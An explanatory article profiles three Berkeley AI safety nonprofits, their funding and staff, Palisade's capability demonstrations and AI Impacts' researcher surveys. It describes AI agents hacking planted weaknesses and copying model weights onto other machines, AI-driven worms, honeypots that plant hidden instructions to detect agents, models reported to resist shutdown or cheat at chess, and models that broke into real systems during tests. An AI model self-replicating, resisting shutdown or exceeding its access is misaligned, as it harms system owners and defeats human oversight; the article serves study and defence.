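# Palisade Research, AI Impacts and other small AI safety groups in Berkeley

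## The groups, their leaders and their funding

Palisade Research, AI Impacts and the AI Futures Project are small nonprofit groups with roots in Berkeley, California. They study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and try to inform officials and the public about them. Their field, AI safety, aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including the harm that could follow if people lost the ability to correct or switch off such systems. Palisade demonstrates what existing AI systems can do, AI Impacts surveys AI researchers, and the AI Futures Project writes scenarios that describe, with dates, how the coming years may go.

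### Palisade Research

Jeffrey Ladish, a computer security specialist, started Palisade in 2023. He had earlier helped build the information security program at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, through his consulting firm, Gordian, according to SCAI's *Jeffrey LADISH* (2025), a biography on a Singapore government conference site. The group began with three people, one of them part-time. In an early recruitment notice, Palisade Research said its purpose was to study how people might misuse current AI systems, and how progress in hacking, deception and persuasion would change the risk of catastrophe. It wanted "concrete demonstrations" to show policymakers, and it listed enthusiasm for explaining the work to journalists and think tanks as an advantage for engineers. It offered salaries of $150,000 to $250,000, which helps explain why groups this small need millions of dollars.

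Palisade's first paper, in October 2023, was about an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. A developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so any safety training has to keep working on other people's computers. Much of the group's later work is about AI agents, which are language models that use tools, such as a command line, to carry out multi-step tasks without being told each step.

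The mission statement has moved in the same direction. Palisade Research now aims to help people and institutions understand enough to "avoid permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents", and the statement no longer mentions human misuse. The change was gradual. Filan (2024) had already introduced Palisade, in the AXRP podcast episode *30 - AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, as a group that studied the offensive abilities of present systems to understand the risk of losing control to AI. Good Ventures' record of a May 2025 grant, *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)*, still used the older wording about misuse.

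By February 2026 Palisade listed eighteen people. Dmitrii Volkov, who left a doctorate at Purdue University to join, leads research, and Eli Tyre leads strategy. Dave Kasten, a former consultant at McKinsey and Booz Allen, runs policy work from Washington. Petr Lebedev, who used to write and direct videos for the science channel Veritasium, leads science communication. Palisade opened a YouTube channel in February 2026. Impala's *Palisade Research*, an entry in a database of nonprofits, lists three board members, two of whom, Ladish and the treasurer Kyle Scott, also work for the group.

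Palisade Research took in $3.2 million in 2024 and spent $1.5 million. But in December 2025 it reported that it had only enough money to last about seven months without new income, until roughly July 2026. It was counting partly on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives to such groups. The Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,133,000 for Palisade, of which $928,000 was a pledge to match other people's gifts and $205,000 was an advance. Palisade, however, told donors that the full $1,133,000 was available as a match. If donors claimed all of it, Palisade expected to keep operating through 2026, hire two to four more research engineers and add two or three people in communications.

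It is hard to judge how close the appeal came to its goal. The counter on its public page, Palisade Research's *Help us research catastrophic AI risks and tell the world*, showed $52,667 in May 2026. Donors could also write to Palisade and give directly, so the actual total could be much higher.

### AI Impacts

AI Impacts is nearly a decade older. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, who later worked at the Alignment Research Center, started it in 2014. By its own account, it grew out of an experiment in ranking charitable causes by structured argument and turned to AI risk later. Its stated aim is to answer questions about the future of AI that bear on decisions people have to make now, and its topics have ranged from trends in computer hardware to the evolution of brains. The group is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older Berkeley nonprofit concerned with AI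 risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, also gives the group's address as Berkeley.

Katja Grace is AI Impacts' lead researcher and by far its best-known figure. *Time* magazine has named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI, according to her website. She says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she led the group's main product, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

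AI Impacts grew from two full-time staff to seven during 2022, hiring from more than 250 applicants, according to an update by Harlan Stewart and Grace on LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety publish. In October 2023 its wiki listed four full-time staff. A 2024 version of its website listed all four as past contributors, though one of them, Jeffrey Heninger, kept posting to its blog until July of that year. The group published nothing on the blog between mid-December 2024 and the end of October 2025, and it was not hiring in July 2026. AI Impacts now seems closer to a recurring survey run by a few people than to a research institute with a steady output.

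One of those people, the software engineer Benjamin Weinstein-Raun, also works for Palisade. In February 2026 Palisade's staff list described him as a senior researcher there and as acting director of AI Impacts.

### The AI Futures Project

Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project in October 2024 as Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc. The evidence that it is based in Berkeley is weaker than for the other groups. *AI Futures Project*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki copied from Wikipedia, gives Berkeley as the place of founding, but the group's website lists only email addresses for contact.

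Kokotajlo left a doctorate in philosophy to work at AI Impacts, then moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk and then to OpenAI, where he worked on governance and scenario planning. He writes on the AI Futures Project's blog that he quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

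The AI Futures Project (2025) justified its work in an appeal for funds by arguing that too few people have thought AGI through in detail. It said that many influential people barely think about it, and that even those who work on it full-time make avoidable mistakes, such as underestimating how much AI companies could do with systems they use internally or giving too little weight to the US executive branch.

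The team had seven people in December 2026. Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen lead the research under Kokotajlo. Lifland is a forecaster who ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Larsen earlier founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization, and that experience is relevant because the group recommends policies as well as predicting events. Romeo Dean works on chips and Brendan Halstead on AI capabilities, while Lauren Mangla and Nicole Sanna run the organization. Jonas Vollmer, chief operating officer in 2025, is no longer listed as a member.

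The AI Futures Project has had less trouble with money than Palisade. To last through 2026, it asked for $1.9 million if it made no new job offers and up to $4.7 million if it made as many as five. By September 2025 it had received $4.49 million, of which $1.44 million came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors. It now names the Fund and "a major individual donor" as its main sources of income.

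### Shared funders and staff

The other large funder is Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its grants appear in its own *AI Impacts — General Support* and *Palisade Research General Support*, and in the Good Ventures record.

| Recipient | Source of money | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Open Philanthropy, via MIRI | 2020 | $50,000 |
| AI Impacts | Open Philanthropy | 2022 | $364,893 |
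| AI Impacts | Open Philanthropy, for the expert survey | between 2020 and 2023 | $345,000 |
| AI Impacts | Open Philanthropy | 2023 | $620,000 over two years |
| Palisade | Open Philanthropy | 2024 | $1,680,000 |
| Palisade | Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation | 2025 | $1,843,463 |
| Palisade | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $1,133,000, mostly as a matching pledge |
| AI Futures Project | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $2,035,000, including a $500,000 matching pledge |
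| AI Futures Project | private donors | 2025 | $3,050,000 |

Open Philanthropy has recommended a total of about $4.9 million in grants to Palisade and AI Impacts. In 2025 Palisade had support from both Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. AI Impacts is not on the Fund's published list of grants for that year, which doesn't cover earlier rounds. Twelve evaluators each estimated how much good an additional dollar would do at every applicant to the Fund. Tallinn, who provides the money, decided how far to defer to each evaluator, and a program combined their estimates. He could still adjust the result at the end.

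The careers of the staff partly explain why such groups gather in Berkeley, since someone who leaves one employer can find another without changing cities or, often, funders. MIRI houses AI Impacts and at various times employed Weinstein-Raun, Larsen and the Palisade engineer Jeremy Schlatter; Tyre did contract work for it. Mangla came to the AI Futures Project from Constellation, an AI safety research center. New people arrive through training programs such as MATS, where Halstead was a scholar. MATS introduces its participants to the Berkeley safety researchers, according to a grant description copied in Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support*. Redwood Research, which develops ways of monitoring AI agents that may be working against their users, is also in Berkeley. METR and FAR.AI, two more research nonprofits in the same circle, received money from Tallinn's fund in 2025.

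Because of this closeness, the same warning in a demonstration, a survey and a forecast may not amount to three independent confirmations. If the people behind them have worked for one another and draw on the same donors, they may agree partly because of beliefs they held before they began. Funding may also influence results even if no funder asks for a particular one. Open Philanthropy made its grants under the heading "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and a group that decided those risks were small would presumably find it harder to get its grant renewed. Critics have made a version of this charge against the AI Impacts survey, and Grace rejects it.

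Tyre, Palisade's head of strategy, also supports grantmaking at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds Palisade. The Fund has named nine of its twelve evaluators for 2025, and he is not one of them. Holden Karnofsky oversaw grants at Open Philanthropy while married to the president of a major AI company. When he explained his departure in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he cited possible confusion about his role and the "particular power dynamics" of philanthropy. Such a tie connects funders to the industry that the groups examine, so it could soften criticism as easily as encourage alarm.

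Tallinn's fund offers matching pledges partly to make its grantees more independent, since a group has to persuade outside donors before it can collect. A group that fails to persuade them loses the matching money too, and Palisade took on that risk with enough cash for seven months.

### Demonstrations, surveys and forecasts as evidence

A capability demonstration is a test built to show that an AI system can do something dangerous, at least under stated conditions. If an agent breaks into a realistic computer network once, and the testers publish their setup and records, they have shown that such agents can do it. This doesn't establish how often an agent would do so in ordinary use, because the testers chose the conditions to bring the behavior out. A failed attempt is weak evidence that an agent lacks the ability, since a better prompt or better tools might have succeeded. Palisade Research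 made this point about other people's tests in 2025, when it noted that some earlier evaluations had dramatically underestimated AI systems' hacking abilities.

An expert survey can at best show what specialists believe and how widely they differ, provided that those who reply resemble those who do not and the wording does not bias the answers. It cannot show that they are right. In the AI Impacts guide to her methods, Grace writes that she sees little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. She considers them valuable partly because they refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried about it, which had given everyone else a reason to relax.

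A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step account of how events could unfold, offered as a prediction or a plausible path. The AI Futures Project says it draws on extrapolated trends, detailed spreadsheets, conversations with experts, role-playing exercises and "industry rumors". When published, such a forecast can at most show that a sequence of events is coherent under certain assumptions, and state those assumptions so that others can criticize them. Adding detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true as a whole. Ten independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance, have only about a 35 percent chance of all happening. The advantage of a dated scenario is that anyone can later compare it with what happened, as they now can with the one Kokotajlo published in 2021 covering 2022 to 2026.

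## Palisade's demonstrations of what AI agents can do

Palisade published nearly twenty studies and demonstrations between October 2023 and May 2026. The first showed that anyone could remove the safety training from one of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 models for less than $200. By September 2025, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 model had broken into three connected machines on a simulated company network. Palisade and the research organization RAND also studied whether bad actors could make a language model a better assistant for biology labs. They found that extra training on biology texts was unlikely to help, though training for specific tasks probably would, according to Palisade Research's list of publications.

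Most of this work took place under conditions that Palisade chose. One project, a set of decoy servers, instead recorded what real attackers did.

### Self-replication

Self-replication here means that an agent installs and starts a working copy of a model, with its supporting software, on another computer. Earlier researchers had shown agents doing this when given access to the second computer from the start. Others had tested the necessary skills separately. Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on 86 such tasks and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, although all were improving quickly. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) combined breaking into the second computer and copying the model onto it in a single test.

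Each run used two simulated machines. The agent worked on one, and the other ran a web application in which the researchers had planted a single, easily exploited weakness. They told the agent which machine to attack but not what the weakness was, and gave it no help once the run began. A run counted as a success only if the new copy of the model answered requests.

Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the weights of Claude and GPT, so those models could not copy themselves and instead installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Only the Qwen models copied their own weights.

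| Model running the agent | Weights copied | Successes in runs without a refusal | Rate | Rate counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
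| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

The much-publicized rise "from 6 to 81 percent" is the difference between Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 2 to 18 percent for the older model and about 65 to 90 percent for the newer one.

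The rise came from agents getting better at moving about 119 gigabytes of data and getting complicated software to run, while the break-ins hardly changed. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but in 28 of them it then failed to transfer the model's files, and only two runs ended with a working copy. Opus 4.5 also took control every time, and it usually failed at the last step, when the installed copy had to answer. Because the targets were so easy, the test could not have shown much improvement in hacking even if there was some.

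Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring what a model can do. It would mislead anyone who wanted to know how often a user could get the same result, particularly with GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of 82 runs. Refusals also varied across the 22 wordings of the task that the researchers tried.

Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 percent of runs against the first target, but the rate fell to 9 percent at the second step and 6 percent at the third. In a separate trial, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India after a single instruction. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the team then stopped it. Because the trial was run only once, it shows only that such a chain is possible.

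Palisade also built a public simulator, described in The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Using the measured success rates and copying times, it projected 13,000 copies in twelve hours, a doubling about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes that vulnerable machines never run out, and Palisade presents the total as an upper limit.

The outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* accepted the result but thought it less dramatic than it sounded. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said an agent had carried out a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks against deliberately weak systems. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School described it as "a worm with a planner attached" (a worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer). They pointed out that the files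 to be copied are huge and sending them across a monitored company network would attract attention. Watkins thought the nearer danger was criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks.

Air and colleagues concede much of this. Their targets had none of the firewalls or monitoring a real company would use, and exposed useful login details more readily than real applications do. The agents also needed machines with powerful graphics chips, which few servers on the open internet have. Finding such machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, and Palisade did not test that stage. The researchers do not dispute the danger from criminals, since they discuss deliberate release by people before AI systems acting on their own. They also acknowledge that current models may have no lasting drive to copy themselves.

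Palisade's argument depends on how AI agents are likely to develop. Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4 while running on a single chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, whereas companies typically take ten days to notice an intruder. If the copies are on many people's computers, nobody can shut them all down from one place.

Later work has weakened the objection about easy targets. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues released an AI-driven worm on an isolated network of 33 machines. The weaknesses were again planted, but they were ones common in real company networks. In fifteen week-long runs, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines, about 62 percent of the network. The need for expensive hardware may not last either. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman estimated in *AI models may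 be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be months away from slowly copying themselves across cheap household devices such as TV boxes.

Models have also broken into real systems by mistake. As Common Dreams reported, an OpenAI model broke into two outside companies in July 2026, and Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. These incidents show that agents can get into systems that nobody weakened for them. They don't show a model trying to spread, so the experts' judgment that misuse by people is the more immediate problem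 still looks right.

### Hacking contests

In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), teams solve security puzzles to find hidden strings. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three live contests and reported the results in *GPT-5 at CTFs*. Its best result was 25th place in the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, one of the highest-rated events of 2025. It placed 49th of 474 teams in another contest and 43rd of 518 in the third.

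GPT-5 outperformed 93 percent of the 368 teams that solved at least one puzzle, which Palisade announced as outperforming 93 percent of humans. A person had to choose the contests, give the model each puzzle, sometimes by pasting it into ChatGPT, and return the error message when an answer failed. The puzzles were new, so GPT-5 could not have memorized the answers. It solved one cryptography puzzle in 35 minutes. The fastest human team took 25 minutes, and the median for the human teams that solved it was almost six hours. Those teams' times were counted from when the organizers posted the puzzle, whether or not anyone was working on it.

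In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), another team reported a similar result. Its agent briefly led a 48-hour industrial security contest in 2025 and finished sixth. Still, Reworr and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that AI could not yet carry out a complete cyber operation without human guidance.

That limit lasted about a year. On December 1, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the hardest simulated company network it had built, without human help, in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The network had stronger security than the institute's previous ones, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. As of April, no model before Claude Mythos Preview had got through even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

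GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The conditions favored the attacker because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

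Palisade recommended in the CTF paper that governments test leading models continuously and directly. The British result supports that advice, but it also suggests that a small nonprofit is no longer best placed to do the testing. The institute could examine models with their cyber safeguards switched off, while Palisade lost more than half of its GPT-5.4 runs to refusals.

### The honeypot

Neither test can show whether anyone is using AI agents to attack real computers. To find out, Palisade ran a honeypot in late 2024 and early 2025, using ten internet addresses in various countries. A honeypot is a decoy server that attracts attackers and records what they do.

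Almost everything that attacks such a server is an ordinary bot, a program that follows a fixed script. Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, used two checks to pick out language models. First, they hid instructions in the server's responses that asked any language model reading them to do something unrelated to the attack. A scripted bot cannot understand the request and carries on as before, but a language model may obey it. A curious person may obey it too, so they also measured reply times. In Palisade's own trials, agents running on GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most scripted bots were just as fast as the agents, so speed can rule out people but not bots. On its public dashboard, Palisade called an attacker a "potential" agent if it followed the instructions and a "confirmed" one if it was also fast.

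In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts and 8 potential agents, or about one per million attempts. A single bot can make thousands of attempts, so this ratio is not the share of attackers who used AI. Reworr and Volkov thought one of the eight was probably a person, because the attacker often paused for more than ten seconds between commands. But any agent that ignored the hidden instructions would have looked like an ordinary bot and gone uncounted.

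Reworr and Volkov add that their servers recorded only a small part of the world's attacks. They monitored publicly accessible remote-login services, while the most capable attackers may focus on better-protected targets. Their method also misses people who use AI for help but do the hacking themselves, and it had been tested in only one limited trial.

Reworr returned to the problem with different co-authors in *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, November 2026). They note that developers increasingly train models to resist hidden instructions, so a honeypot like Palisade's would now miss more of the agents that visit it. Their new decoys withhold something the attacker wants until the attacker supplies information, such as a written explanation of a change. They could tell from the answers which of 15 models was behind an attack about 90 percent of the time. Agents are also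 getting better at recognizing honeypots. Pasquini and colleagues cite one that recognized 97 percent of open-source honeypots when its instructions included clues to look for, and 19 percent without them.

By then, researchers no longer needed hidden instructions to establish that attackers used such tools. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) studied ARTEX, an open-source attack program built around language models that came out in July 2026 and was being used by criminals and spies by late August. The team used decoys to protect the real system, not just to count attackers, by sending suspected attackers to an isolated copy of it. With decoys in place, Claude Opus 4.8 compromised the real system in 5 of 40 tasks, down from 26. ARTEX went from 20 to none, although nine of its 40 runs with decoys were invalid. Palisade's early warning pointed in the right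 direction, but its figure of one per million covers a few months in 2024 and 2025 and can't be taken as the current rate.

### Reception in the press and in Washington

The self-replication study got international coverage, some of it careful. Min explained in the Euronews article *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that Claude and GPT had installed Qwen, not themselves. The Decoder opened with the rise from 6 to 81 percent and made the same distinction later in its article. Palisade Research says that *The Wall Street Journal*, Fox News, BBC Newshour and *MIT Technology Review* covered its 2025 reports that some models resist being shut down or cheat at chess.

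Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the academic study of AI worms the first item in issue 467 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He expects the internet to become an ecology of attacking and defending agents, and he suggested that people may need to release defensive agents of their own. His comments support Palisade's general concern but do not endorse its research.

Palisade's influence on government is harder to establish. In a public appeal for donations, the group says it has briefed executive branch officials and members of both houses of Congress, and that members have repeatedly cited its research, including in hearings. This is plausible, since Palisade has a policy lead in Washington, but the appeal gives no names, dates or specific hearings that an outsider could look up. The briefings also drew on other groups' evidence, such as METR's charts of how quickly AI capabilities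 are growing, so it would be hard to credit any change of mind to Palisade's own demonstrations.

Palisade's list of publications includes one formal policy submission, from October 2024. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed requiring developers of advanced models and large computing clusters to report to the government. Palisade argued for stronger requirements on models with both civilian and military uses, so that officials could prepare for threats to national security. Palisade also has a YouTube channel, which it uses to try to reach the public without depending on journalists.

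### Publishing the attack code

Palisade released the full setup for its self-replication study, including the practice targets, agent instructions and scripts, along with records of the runs. Publishing working attack demonstrations may help attackers.

Guan and colleagues were more cautious with similar research. They kept their worm's code private, removed details of its design from the public paper and informed several Canadian government bodies before publication. They are working with the University of Toronto on a way for vetted researchers to request access. They also chose not to add features that would have made the worm harder to detect.

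Part of the contrast arises because Palisade had less to protect. It used general-purpose agent software, with no special tuning, against easy targets it had made itself, so a criminal would learn little from the work about breaking into a real company. Guan and colleagues held back specialized software they had written, which made a small model much more effective.

But Palisade's files will become more useful to attackers as AI models improve, at least for installing the copies. When Palisade ran the same test on three successive versions of Claude Opus, success rose from 6 to 81 percent because the models had improved. Palisade also cannot take the files back. In the CTF paper, Reworr and colleagues gave the same reason for restricting the release of open-weight models.

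The best argument for openness is that other people can check the work. Readers of the Toronto study have to take more on trust because, as Clark noted, its authors did not name the model they used and described only five parts of the system that guided its reasoning. Palisade especially needs to show that its findings are real because it wants officials to act on them. But most of that assurance comes from the detailed counts and the records of individual runs. Palisade could have published those with the sensitive steps removed and given the working scripts only to researchers it had vetted.

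## AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers

In its survey, ESPAI, AI Impacts asks published AI researchers when machines will outperform people and what might follow. Grace and John Salvatier ran the first round in 2016 with three collaborators, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). They received 352 replies, from 21 percent of the people they contacted. The 2022 round drew 738 replies (17 percent), and the October 2023 round drew 2,778 (15 percent). The 2023 round was the largest survey of AI researchers that Grace and her co-authors knew of. They posted its results online in January 2024, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published them in October 2025.

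AI Impacts does not seem to have published the results of the 2024 round. Grace wrote in July 2025, in the forum thread *AI researcher surveys with similar results to Katja Grace*, that they "should be out soon", and she said much the same that October. The latest available answers are therefore from October 2023, which is a long time ago in this field.

### How the survey works

In 2016 and 2022, the survey went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. For 2023, Grace and colleagues added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to every author whose address they could find. Of 20,066 addresses, 18,459 worked. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They offered $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes, because a trial had shown that many more people replied when offered a reward.

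Each respondent sees only some of the questions, which software assigns at random. This keeps the survey short and makes the people who get each question a random sample of all respondents. In 2023, each respondent who got the questions about specific tasks estimated dates for four of the 39 tasks, so each task got about 250 estimates.

The best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimate when HLMI will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, assuming nothing seriously disrupts science in the meantime. Half of them estimate how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent (the fixed-probability wording), and the other half estimate the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-year wording).

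Suppose a researcher gets the fixed-probability wording in October 2023 and answers 5, 20 and 50 years. Her answers cover only three dates, so the analysts estimate her opinion for every other year by fitting a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with one parameter for its shape and another for how far it stretches over time. They choose the parameters that minimize the squared gaps between the curve and her answers. A shape of about 1.6 and a scale of about 15.5 years give probabilities of 9, 50 and 90 percent at her three dates, which is very close to her answers. The curve also gives probabilities for dates she didn't name, such as 24 percent by 2033.

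The analysts then average everyone's probabilities for each year. If one researcher's curve gives 50 percent for 2043 and two others give 10 and 75 percent, the average is 45 percent. The yearly averages form a single curve, and the headline date is the year it reaches 50 percent.

Her answers are the median answers to the fixed-probability wording, as listed in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis that AI Impacts published. People who got the fixed-year wording gave much later forecasts, with median answers of a 10 percent chance within 10 years, 30 percent within 20 and 50 percent within 40. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording of a question when the substance is the same. The averaged curve reaches 50 percent after 17 years with the fixed-probability wording and after 34 with the fixed-year wording. The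 same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues say they do not know which wording is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

The gamma curve is a smaller problem. It has only two parameters, so it cannot always match a respondent's three answers, and Adamczewski found some poor fits. One respondent thought HLMI or a similar milestone was 90 percent likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave a probability of 99.98 percent. However, the overall average barely changed when Adamczewski used curves that matched every answer exactly.

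### What the researchers expected

| Round | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated | Median chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release, the 50 percent date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, after moving only one year in the previous six. The larger pool of conferences probably does not explain the change, since Grace and colleagues found that NeurIPS and ICML authors gave nearly the same answers as everyone else.

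Respondents expected the automation of all occupations 69 years after HLMI, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is puzzling because occupations consist of tasks, so those machines should be able to do every job. Different people answered the two questions, and those asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Grace and colleagues say they cannot explain the gap.

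Anyone who quotes 2047 alone is therefore choosing the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the preprint and found that seven gave a date for at least one of these milestones. Six gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the later one. He recommends combining the questions, which produces a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. These figures also depend on using the median of respondents' probabilities instead of the mean, a choice he has very little confidence in. His way of showing how much respondents disagree is more clearly an improvement. It shows that, for 2048, a quarter of them put the chance below 1 percent and another quarter put it above 60 percent.

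The figure of 5 percent for human extinction comes from several questions. Everyone divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5 percent and the mean 9 percent. Each person also got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity:

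| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Caused by people's inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The figure in the second row should not be higher than the one in the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Separate groups answered the questions, but each was a random sample of the same people. Describing a particular route to disaster apparently made disaster seem more likely. The answers are good evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

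In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes of HLMI more likely than bad ones, although nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. More than half of respondents thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. They disagreed about pace, with 35 percent saying they would feel most hopeful if progress were slower over the next five years and 38 percent if it were faster. Respondents agreed most clearly that society should give safety research a higher priority, which 70 percent favored, up from 49 percent in 2016. Pillay (2024), profiling Grace for *Time*, exaggerated this agreement by writing that the researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritize it.

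### Criticisms and Grace's replies

About 85 percent of the people contacted in 2023 did not take part. If their views differed from those of the people who did, the results suffer from non-response bias. Grace answered this and other criticisms in the AI Impacts FAQ in October 2025. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 percent, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10 percent. A more recent survey of AI researchers, of similar size, got 4 percent. These comparisons show that 15 percent is a respectable rate, but not that the people who replied were typical.

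Grace and colleagues tested that more directly by looking up public information about 369 respondents and 589 people who had not replied. Industry researchers were 61 percent as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66 percent as common. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to reply. Their lower response rate probably made the results less alarming, since researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than those from Europe and North America and gave a median extinction risk of 10 percent, compared with 5 percent. But comparing jobs and countries cannot show whether worried researchers were more likely to respond than otherwise similar people who were less worried.

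Grace's better reply to that is that some respondents had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so concern about AI risk is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey. Their median probability for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5 percent. Of those who answered any question, 95 percent reached the end, so few people can have quit out of annoyance at the extinction questions.

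This is a convincing defense of the 5 percent median, but a weaker one of another widely quoted result, that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9 percent. If they were overrepresented, the 38 to 51 percent range would be too high, though the overall median might not change. The size of the effect is hard to estimate from the paper because two of its figures conflict. In one, 71 percent of those who had thought a lot gave more than a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. In the other, the median for people who had thought more was 5 percent.

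Other criticisms concern the survey's wording. People asked for a percentage may write 5 when they mean a tiny risk. In a separate study, members of the public gave extinction risks almost a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that this explains her results, because someone who believes the risk is one in a million would more naturally write 0 or 1 than 5, and many respondents gave much higher figures, which are unlikely to be mistakes of this kind. She also points out that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

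She concedes more about what the answers mean. "Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers futures in which everyone dies and ones in which people survive without power, and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. Calling the result a "5 percent risk of extinction" is therefore misleading, and a future round could ask about extinction separately.

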